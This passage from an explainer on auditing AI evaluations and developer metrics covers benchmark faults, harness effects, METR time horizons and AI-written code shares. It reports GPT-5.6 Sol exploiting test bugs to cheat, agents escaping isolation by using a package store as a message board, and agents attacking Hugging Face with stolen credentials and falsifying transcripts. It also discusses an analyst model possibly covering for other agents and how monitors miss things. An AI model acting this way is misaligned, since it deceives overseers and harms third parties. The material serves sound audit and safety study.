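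If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could fairly score above about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, partly by remembering material from their training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that all three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while exposure in training raised them, and auditors can't separate the two effects using the pass rate alone.

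OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

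The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through. It could also be lower, because the engineers knew they were looking at suspicious tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault. They sensibly reached their own view before consulting the AI's analysis. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers gave this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

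Top scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark, even if it solved every sound one. It may have given wrong answers that lenient tests accepted, guessed unstated requirements, or reproduced the original fix from its training data. An auditor would learn which of these happened by reading those passes.

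OpenAI conducted both audits with engineers it had hired, and neither account mentions an outside check of the verdicts. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, since finding a task faulty would excuse its models' failures on it. But it also reported faults that had raised its scores, and it published examples from SWE-bench Verified that anyone can examine. The SWE-bench Pro audit has some outside support, since the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June, according to The Decoder.

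### Errors in the answer key of FrontierMath

A scorer that compares a model's answer with a stored one will reject every correct answer if the stored one is wrong. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people reviewed the flags, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%.

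Ordinary use of the benchmark had exposed far fewer errors than the systematic review did. In *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, an account of an earlier evaluation, Epoch AI reported faults in two problems that GPT-5.2 Pro should have received credit for solving. The systematic review led to changes in 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group.

The corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This would be expected if the faulty problems had lowered every model's score by a similar amount. The original scores were therefore still a fairly good guide to which model was better at mathematics, but not to how much a model could do, which is what safety thresholds usually depend on.

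Epoch reviewed its own benchmark, FrontierMath, and its account mentions no outside check of the corrections. An outsider could examine only the 12 problems that Epoch has made public. Epoch keeps the others private so that models can't train on them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch has tested whether this access gave OpenAI an advantage by comparing results on the problems it held out from OpenAI with results on the rest. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the held-out problems (50%) and 5 of the others (18%), so there was no sign of over-fitting. An auditor could also review a random sample of the private problems under a confidentiality agreement.

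### Running the test again

The Frontier Model Forum recommends rerunning results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, since few auditors have the resources to repeat everything. The 12% result qualifies for a rerun because it is close to the 15% limit. Because results vary by chance, a rerun of all 200 attempts would cast much doubt on the original only if it came out above about 18% or below about 6%.

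Repeating the reference solutions is a more precise test because a fixed script has none of a model's randomness. If the same script passes on one run and fails on the next, something in the harness is unreliable. OpenAI found this problem in the original SWE-bench, where some tests could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python.

### Changing the harness

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

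ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which shortens a long history by summarising it. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

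| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The choice of harness changes the score by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and by more than 80 at low effort, so an auditor can't measure the effect of a harness once and subtract it from later results. In the Standard harness, the model also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, which is odd enough that it would justify reading some transcripts.

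Reading transcripts can show that something is wrong without showing why. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored under 1%. This prompted OpenAI to examine how its newer GPT-5.6 Sol played. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the model seemed not too bright at first, much as ARC Prize had found with GPT-5.5. But the harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every action and dropping its oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

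OpenAI ran that experiment on its own model and reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. ARC Prize's results for Astra are good outside evidence that such settings matter, though they concern a different model.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it gives each model the same minimal interface. OpenAI instead recommends evaluations that use its product settings, because these match how people use the models. This recommendation suits OpenAI commercially, but OpenAI is right that its product settings reflect what customers get.

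When testing a model against a safety threshold, an auditor should give most weight to the harness in which the model does best, since a capable attacker would use that one. A score of 12% in a plain harness would understate what an attacker could achieve if better memory settings raised it to 30%. But the Provider Adapter harness carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so an auditor has less to read when a result looks strange.

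Whichever harness the auditor chooses, all the scores being compared have to come from it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. In the Standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

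### ExploitGym as OpenAI ran it

An auditor who has read a benchmark's paper may still know little about the version a developer ran. Wijk and colleagues trace the agents' mistaken belief in a transcript check to the ExploitGym paper, which describes a judge. OpenAI's configuration had no judge, so whether an attempt passed depended only on the flag. In the paper's results for GPT-5.5, leaving out the judge would have raised the number of successes from 120 to 210.

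The flag was also weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because the agents could calculate it without attacking anything. Wang and colleagues describe it as unobtainable without unauthorised code execution, but within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how the software generated the flags. One agent later extracted the real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the calculated version. Wijk and colleagues believe OpenAI's scorer would have accepted a calculated flag.

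A test with a known wrong answer would have exposed both faults. The auditor could calculate a flag, submit it without touching the target, and see whether the harness recorded a success. To check only whether the judge was active, the auditor could submit a stored run in which the agent had used an unrelated flaw. The auditor should also ask for the configuration files from an actual run and compare them with the paper, because staff may not remember which parts they switched off.

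Some ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post by a contributor to Epoch AI's newsletter, reports that the benchmark's developers estimated by email that 60% to 70% of the tasks were solvable with the software defences off. By that estimate, the other 30% to 40%, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, could not be exploited as intended. The estimate is expert judgement, not a test result, and the unsolvable share would probably be higher with the defences on. The post does not establish whether OpenAI had them on.

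Impossible tasks change what a score means. In a post on GPT-6 Astra's launch, the software developer Simon Willison lists ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every success used the intended flaw, Astra solved between 61% and 71% of the tasks that could be solved, which is much more worrying than 42%. But if the scorer accepted any flag, the agent may have found another way into some of the impossible tasks, and the 61% to 71% estimate would not be valid. An auditor would therefore need to find out whether OpenAI used the judge for these scores before interpreting them.

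A scorer that checks only for flags also gives no credit when a model correctly reports that a task is impossible. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that the flaw was not exploitable. Some of those conclusions may well have been right, but the benchmark counted them all as failures.

### Testing isolation

The shared package store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board ran on Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory's makers did not design it to stop users from communicating with each other. Agents could see which packages others were fetching, and the permissions they needed to install packages also let them leave messages. An auditor who inspected only one agent's container could easily have missed this, because the agents communicated through a service outside it.

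To test isolation, the auditor should start several containers side by side, exactly as in the real evaluation. The auditor tries to write a unique string from one container to every service the containers share, then looks for it from the others. The auditor should also try to reach an outside server they control from a container and check whether any request arrives. A clean result applies only to the configuration tested, so the auditor must repeat the test whenever the developer adds a service or changes permissions.

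Poor isolation makes the measurement less reliable even when it harms nobody outside the test. Some agents with the same task formed teams, so a success no longer showed what one agent could do alone. Attempts that share information also aren't independent, so the usual margins of error are too narrow. Other agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and seem to have loaded them into the store's cache. Wijk and colleagues never saw the store serve one of these in place of the original, but they think the administrator access agents gained later would have made this straightforward. An auditor can detect such a swap by comparing the target's hash at the start of the run with its hash when the agent submits its answer.

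A lack of escape attempts is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness where the model could write and run code, and saw no sign that it tried to break out of the sandbox. That is reassuring about Astra's behavior in puzzle games, but it does not show that the sandbox would have stopped an attempt.

The auditor should also find out how quickly the developer would notice a leak. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. With the developer's agreement, an auditor could have a test agent contact a harmless outside server, without warning the monitoring staff, and measure how long they take to raise the alarm.

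## How auditors test what a metric means

Even when a harness works perfectly, the result depends on what the developer counts. In the cyberattack example, the result was 12% when counted by attempt and 30% when counted by task. Developers also publish metrics about their own operations, such as the share of their code that AI writes. Auditors have no answer key for these metrics, so they have to find out what the developer counted and how.

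A hypothetical company merges 100 code changes into its shared codebase in a month. AI wrote 60 of the changes, at 200 lines each, and people wrote the other 40, at 50 lines each. AI's share is 60% by change and 86% by line (12,000 out of 14,000). If 8,000 of AI's lines are in generated files, which a tool fills in automatically and nobody reads, excluding them lowers AI's share by line to 67% (4,000 out of 6,000). If those 8,000 lines make up 40 entire changes, excluding those changes lowers AI's share by change to 33% (20 out of 60). The company could truthfully publish any of these figures as "the share of our code written by AI".

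### The parts of a metric

Auditors can take a metric apart into seven choices and ask for evidence of each. The table uses the invented company's code share.

| Part | Possible choices | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A change, a line or a character | The written definition and the program that does the counting |
| Numerator | Changes that AI wrote | A list of every item counted, with identifiers |
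| Denominator | All merged changes, or all changes that anyone submitted | A full export from the code repository |
| Exclusions | Generated files, test data, code that staff later deleted | The exclusion rules and a list of what they removed |
| Labelling rule | AI wrote all of the change, most of it or any of it | The instructions for labelling, and a sample of changes with their edit history |
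| Time window | A week, a month or a year, by date written or date merged | Dated records that extend beyond the window on both sides |
| Aggregation | One total for the company, or an average of its teams | The results for each team |

The labelling rule is easy to overlook because it rarely appears next to the number. Suppose people heavily rewrote 15 of the 60 AI changes, and AI suggested a line or two in 25 of the 40 human ones. AI's share is 45% if the company credits it only with changes that nobody heavily rewrote, and 85% if the company credits it with every change it contributed to.

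The time window matters most when a figure is changing quickly. If AI wrote 20 of the first 50 changes in a month and 40 of the last 50, a report on the whole month would give 60%, but a report on the second half would give 80%. The method of aggregation can also change the figure. Suppose one team merges 80 changes, 56 of them by AI (70%), and another merges 20, four of them by AI (20%). The company's total is still 60%, but the average of the two teams' percentages is 45%.

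### Three tests

With the definition and the raw data, an auditor can run three separate tests:

1. Recompute the number under the stated definition.
2. Recompute it under reasonable alternative definitions.
3. Ask whether the quantity supports the claim that the developer makes from it.

Recomputing a metric from its stated definition catches arithmetic errors and programs that don't match the definition. The auditor should write a new program to do this, because rerunning the developer's program would repeat its mistakes.

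Recomputing a metric under alternative definitions shows how much of the result comes from the developer's choices. The auditor should list the alternatives before seeing any results, since anyone who tries enough definitions will find one that gives an alarming or reassuring answer. If all the reasonable versions fall between 58% and 63%, the choice of definition hardly matters. The invented company's code share runs from 33% to 86%, so a report that gives only one figure would leave out how much it depends on the definition.

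A number can pass both tests and still not support the claim. The invented company produced 14,000 lines where people alone wrote 2,000, and its managers might conclude that AI has made the company seven times as productive. The line count is correct, but it doesn't show how long people would have taken to write the other 12,000 lines or whether anyone needed them.

### METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol

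METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) cautioned in January that this is not the length of time an AI can work independently. A model might finish a ten-hour task in 20 minutes, or run for days on something a person would do in an hour.

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, typically with eight attempts at each, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve, then:

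chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit the results. For a model with *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, the curve gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. The same model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), or about 1 hour 11 minutes. Both the 50% and 80% lengths summarize the curve correctly, but the 80% length matters more to a company that wants reliable work from the model.

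When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended mainly on the labelling rule. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

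| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

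The figures differ so much because METR has few long tasks and the curve is shallow. With *β* = 0.6, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of about 45%, 71% and 84% on tasks that take a person 16 hours. The suite contains only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the difference between 45% and 84% is about 12 tasks. METR's curves for GPT-5.6 Sol may have other slopes, but on any shallow curve a moderate change in the success rate produces a very large change in the horizon. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the horizons of 71 and 270 hours are extrapolations.

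Each treatment assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it would not have solved those tasks honestly, which probably understates its ability. Counting them as successes credits it with software skills it may not have, although finding a hidden answer also takes some skill. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the remaining runs are typical, and in this case it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

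METR therefore did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it, and an auditor would want to test the scores OpenAI shared.

An auditor with more time could fix the bugs that the model exploited and rerun those tasks to see whether the model can solve them without cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so the auditor could test whether clearer instructions reduce cheating.

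### A correction to METR's calculation

Auditors' own metrics can be wrong too. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that the program it used to fit curves to its results had mistakenly penalized steep curves. All the curves came out slightly too shallow, which exaggerated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR published the old and new values for every model side by side, so readers could see how much of any change came from the correction.

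METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and the raw data, so outsiders can recompute the results. But when the code contained an error, rerunning it would have reproduced the wrong numbers. An auditor who wrote a new program from the formula could have noticed that it gave lower time horizons than METR had published.

After correcting the mistake, METR tried many other reasonable changes to the calculation. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time and was therefore the most sensitive to them:

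| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Strangely, giving the model a better record on short tasks lowers its score. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and the program fits a flatter curve to account for those failures. Without them, it can fit a steeper curve, which drops to 50% sooner. When better results lower a score, an auditor learns that the metric partly measures something else, in this case the rate of careless errors on easy tasks.

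Errors in the task lengths matter because METR often does not know how long a task takes. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In the March analysis, METR calculated that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The estimates for the longest tasks are therefore likely to be too high, and a model that solves those tasks gets too much credit. METR stresses that its adjustment for this is very uncertain.

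The gap between Claude Opus 4.6's results on public and private tasks raised the possibility that it had seen the public ones in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the public tasks responsible for most of the gap. METR suspects that a handful of tasks can shift the result by this much.

METR reports that results from reasonable alternative methods generally stayed within its published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. But most of the alternatives lowered the recent 50% horizons, which suggests the published figures for the strongest models are somewhat too high. METR still regards the choice of tasks as a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of method.

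### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR applied the same tests to a developer's metric when it assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into one score, using its own version of an index from Epoch AI. METR divided the score's growth rate since October 2025 by its growth rate before then. METR reported a ratio of 1.9 when it included unreleased models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

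That interval applies to only one method of analysing the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. The 1.4 figure probably describes the whole industry rather than Anthropic. But because the range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values well below and above 2, the index alone cannot settle whether Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed.

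The estimated acceleration depends on the earlier period as much as the recent one, because it is the recent growth rate divided by the earlier rate. Suppose a score grew by 10 points a year in the earlier period and has grown by 19 points a year recently. The ratio is 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and 13 points a year would have been typical, using the typical rate lowers the ratio to about 1.5. According to Infobae, METR warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also noted that the index measures tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate the real improvement. On the other hand, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, which would make the estimate too low.

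Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. METR had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

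Even accurate answers would not imply that the company moves 12 times as fast. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If half the work is sped up 12 times and the other half is unchanged, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8. This effect, known as Amdahl's law, could reconcile the polls with METR's 1.9. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. To explain the gap between the two figures, an auditor could measure how long finished code waits for a reviewer.

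### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from a prototype that Anthropic calls the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

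The 26% is the share of work at AL4. Anthropic also says that more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4 and none is at AL5, so around two thirds is at AL3. The 26% figure therefore depends heavily on the boundary between "close direction" and "supervision", which two reasonable people could easily draw in different places. If an engineer gives Claude a one-line instruction and then corrects its approach four times, the task could belong at either level.

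According to Envisioning, a site that catalogues research, Epoch AI's scale comes with a list of AI research tasks, and its creators call the first version provisional. They expect to revise the categories, descriptions and ratings. An auditor needs to know which version Anthropic used, and whether it used the same one for February and August.

Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. These records probably cover some kinds of work much better than others. A researcher who spends two days thinking about why a training run failed may leave one message, while an agent that tidies up code leaves many records. If each record counts equally, the index will give too much weight to the tasks that AI does most often. Counting hours of human effort instead would reduce this problem, but it would give too little weight to tasks that Claude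 leads, because they take people little time.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Mint's report mentions no comparison between the models' ratings and human ones. Without such a comparison, readers have no error rates they could use to correct the 26%. If the rater missed 5% of the work that Claude really leads and wrongly counted 10% of the other work as led by Claude, a true share of 19% would come out as 26%.

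The February figure of under 1% is a partial check on the rater's errors. If the same rater marked both months, it must rarely have rated other work as AL4 by mistake in February, because wrongly promoting even 10% of that work would have pushed the figure above 1%. Such errors may have become more common since, because there is probably more AL3 work now that the rater could mistake for AL4. The rise from under 1% to 26% is therefore better evidence that a large change happened than of its exact size.

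To recompute the index, an auditor would need:

- the task list and level definitions, with their version numbers
- the complete set of records from which Anthropic drew its sample, and the query or random process that drew it
- the rule for splitting records into tasks and weighting them
- the name and version of the rating model, its prompt, and its rating of each task
- the ratings for February, and enough of the original records to rate some of them again.

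The auditor could then pick 200 tasks at random, mostly from near the boundary between AL3 and AL4, and have several people rate them without seeing the model's answers. How much the raters disagree would show the limit on the index's precision. The auditor should also interview the staff who did some of the tasks, since a Slack thread may not show how much a person contributed.

Readers may take a much broader claim from the index than it supports. A 26% share at AL4 does not mean that Anthropic needs 26% fewer researchers or works 26% faster. The share also counts every kind of task equally unless the company weights them by importance. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That conclusion is compatible with the 26% share, because AI may lead many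 small tasks but few of the most important ones.

### Other figures published with the index

Anthropic released several other numbers at the same time, and an outsider can find problems with some of them using only arithmetic. The company said that one monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week, or one to two in every 1,000. That implies 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, or some 220 million to 440 million in August. If both monitors covered the same agents, each transcript would contain only about two to five decisions, which is very few for an agent doing research. The most likely explanation is that the two figures have different denominators, and an auditor should ask for both. A low rate of blocked decisions could also mean either that the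 agents behave well or that the monitor misses things.

Anthropic also reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, as did about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. These figures come from a single week in July, so the auditor should ask for other weeks. Ghaffary changes their meaning in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, which describes 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources going to "safety monitoring". This version treats both figures as shares of all the company's computing and narrows safety work to monitoring. A developer can make such errors less likely by printing the full definition beside each number.

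### AI-written code at Google and Anthropic

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Earlier that year, a Google research post, *AI in Software Engineering at Google* (2024), reported that 50% of code characters were completed with AI's help. The post divided the characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones typed by hand, leaving out pasted text. If an engineer accepts 500 characters, types 500 and pastes 1,000, the AI share is 50% by this rule, but it would be 25% if pasted text counted toward the total. Excluding pasted text can therefore double the result, though that may not be why Pichai's figure was lower.

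Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much higher share, saying that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The headline of The Decoder's article on the document puts the share at over 90%. These figures don't show that Anthropic uses AI three times as much as Google, because Anthropic's is 19 months newer than Pichai's and coding tools changed enormously in between. The companies may also differ in how they count generated files, AI code that people rewrote, and small suggestions inside human code. To compare them fairly, an auditor would have to apply one labelling rule to both companies' repositories for the same month.

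A high share of AI-written code does not mean that a company releases more software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may improve quality, which a count of releases would not show. But an auditor should be sceptical of any claim about output that relies on lines, changes or commits (saved sets of edits).

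AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In an earlier staff survey by Anthropic, such work, including optional tools and exploratory projects, made up 27% of the tasks employees did with Claude's help. If the same were true of the 60 AI changes at the invented company, about 16 would be extra. Leaving those out would lower AI's share from 60% to 52%. The extra work may be valuable, but it did not replace work that people were already doing.

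### When the definition changes

Developers often replace a metric when they find a better one, and readers may mistake the change for progress. Anthropic's publications have reported that employees use Claude in 60% of their work, that it writes over 80% of merged code, and that it leads 26% of research and development and at least collaborates on more than 90% of it. The first figure comes from employees' own estimates, the second from code, and the other two from model ratings of work records. These figures measure different things, so plotting them on one chart would not show a real trend.

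When a developer changes a definition, the auditor should ask for at least one period calculated both ways. If the old method gives 60% for June and the new one gives 70%, a later figure of 75% under the new method is a rise of five points, not 15. The auditor also needs to know when the developer decided on the change and why. A company may have a good reason to switch from counting lines of code to counting code changes just before its figure would have crossed a threshold, but the auditor should look for a record of that reason written before the results were known.

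### Metrics made for one company

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that only direct evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. This is a good argument for internal metrics, because a benchmark score is weak evidence of whether engineers trust the model with real work, and a measure designed for every company might miss the tasks that matter most at one of them. Companies also organise code differently, so counting code changes might work well at one and badly at another. Business Today reports that Anthropic would like other developers to publish similar measurements regularly.

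When only one company uses a metric, outsiders have nothing to compare it with, and the company can adjust it without anyone noticing. Anthropic could keep its index and address much of this problem by fixing the definition for a year, publishing the results under two or three alternative definitions, and letting an auditor rate a sample of the same work. It could do all of this without publishing the Slack messages. Comparing Anthropic with Google or OpenAI would still require a shared measure. The companies could start with a simple one, such as AI's share of merged changes and of merged lines, counted with and without generated files.

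## How auditors check their own analysis tools

When there are more transcripts than people can read, auditors have to use an AI model to read them, and that model can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of them millions of tokens long. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to read a single transcript of two million tokens (roughly 1.5 million words).

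The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) looked for models that cheated on its tests. It considered checking every transcript by hand infeasible, so it had AI models review the transcripts. UK AISI analyses transcripts to find out why agents fail, since the cause may be a bug or a refusal rather than a lack of ability. It worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this.

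### How the Hugging Face investigators used AI

Wijk and colleagues started with twelve classifier sweeps over the full set of transcripts. In each sweep, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts section by section for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.

Analysis agents, also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, searched the transcripts for context, and wrote well over a thousand pages of conclusions. The investigators spot-checked this work by reading passages from many transcripts. The analysis agents had chosen most of these passages, but some were random and OpenAI researchers had suggested others. The investigators did not have time to read much of the final analysis from three of the twelve sweeps, those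 on joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

The investigation depended for its analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model supplied by the company under investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it.

### The errors that the investigators disclosed

Some of the analysis agents' errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left out a large amount of data when it made an early draft of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An auditor can catch the first kind of error by comparing the number of records behind a figure with the number in the dataset, and the second by asking for the file and line that support each claimed difference.

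Misleading summaries are harder to catch because every statement in them may be true. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, and described the change as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had another analysis agent review the case. Its assessment was worse, suggesting that the first agent may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

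Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that its summaries made the agents' reasoning look too innocent and their teamwork too impressive.

An early sweep for deception missed the falsified tool outputs, which the investigators discovered only in follow-up work. They then added a sweep for transcript tampering, which led them to the 96 transcripts with clear evidence of falsification. But it missed several cases they knew about, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that had set up the message board.

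Other sweeps raised false alarms. A search for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. Results also depended on how the behaviour was defined. One classifier put the share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts at 20% or more, while earlier estimates based on looser criteria were about 50%.

These problems were partly expected. Wijk and colleagues cite METR's Frontier Risk Report from May, which found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. They believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but say a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

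That is a good reason to use AI, but not to rely so heavily on one company's models. The investigators also published no error rates for their sweeps, so readers cannot tell how much to adjust the counts.

### The possibility of a deceptive analyst

The errors described so far could all be honest mistakes. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not have been robust to deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to cover for those agents. The investigators noticed no lies but are not confident they would have detected any.

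Critics of the investigation argue that this makes the method unacceptable if models really do scheme together. They say it might work well enough while the models are merely careless, but would fail when an outside investigation matters most.

How much harm a deceptive analyst could do depends on the finding. If GPT-5.6 Sol reports that an agent attacked Hugging Face, a person can check the passage, but if it reports that no agent tried to do something, there is no passage to check. This second kind includes the investigators' findings that agents very rarely reasoned about evading detection by humans and that none managed to edit earlier entries in its transcript. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the company's own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far, but this is only the researchers' statement.

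The falsified outputs could also have fooled GPT-5.6 Sol even if it analyzed the transcripts honestly. They were meant for an automated scorer that did not exist, but a few weeks later the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the same transcripts.

### Correcting a count for the classifier's errors

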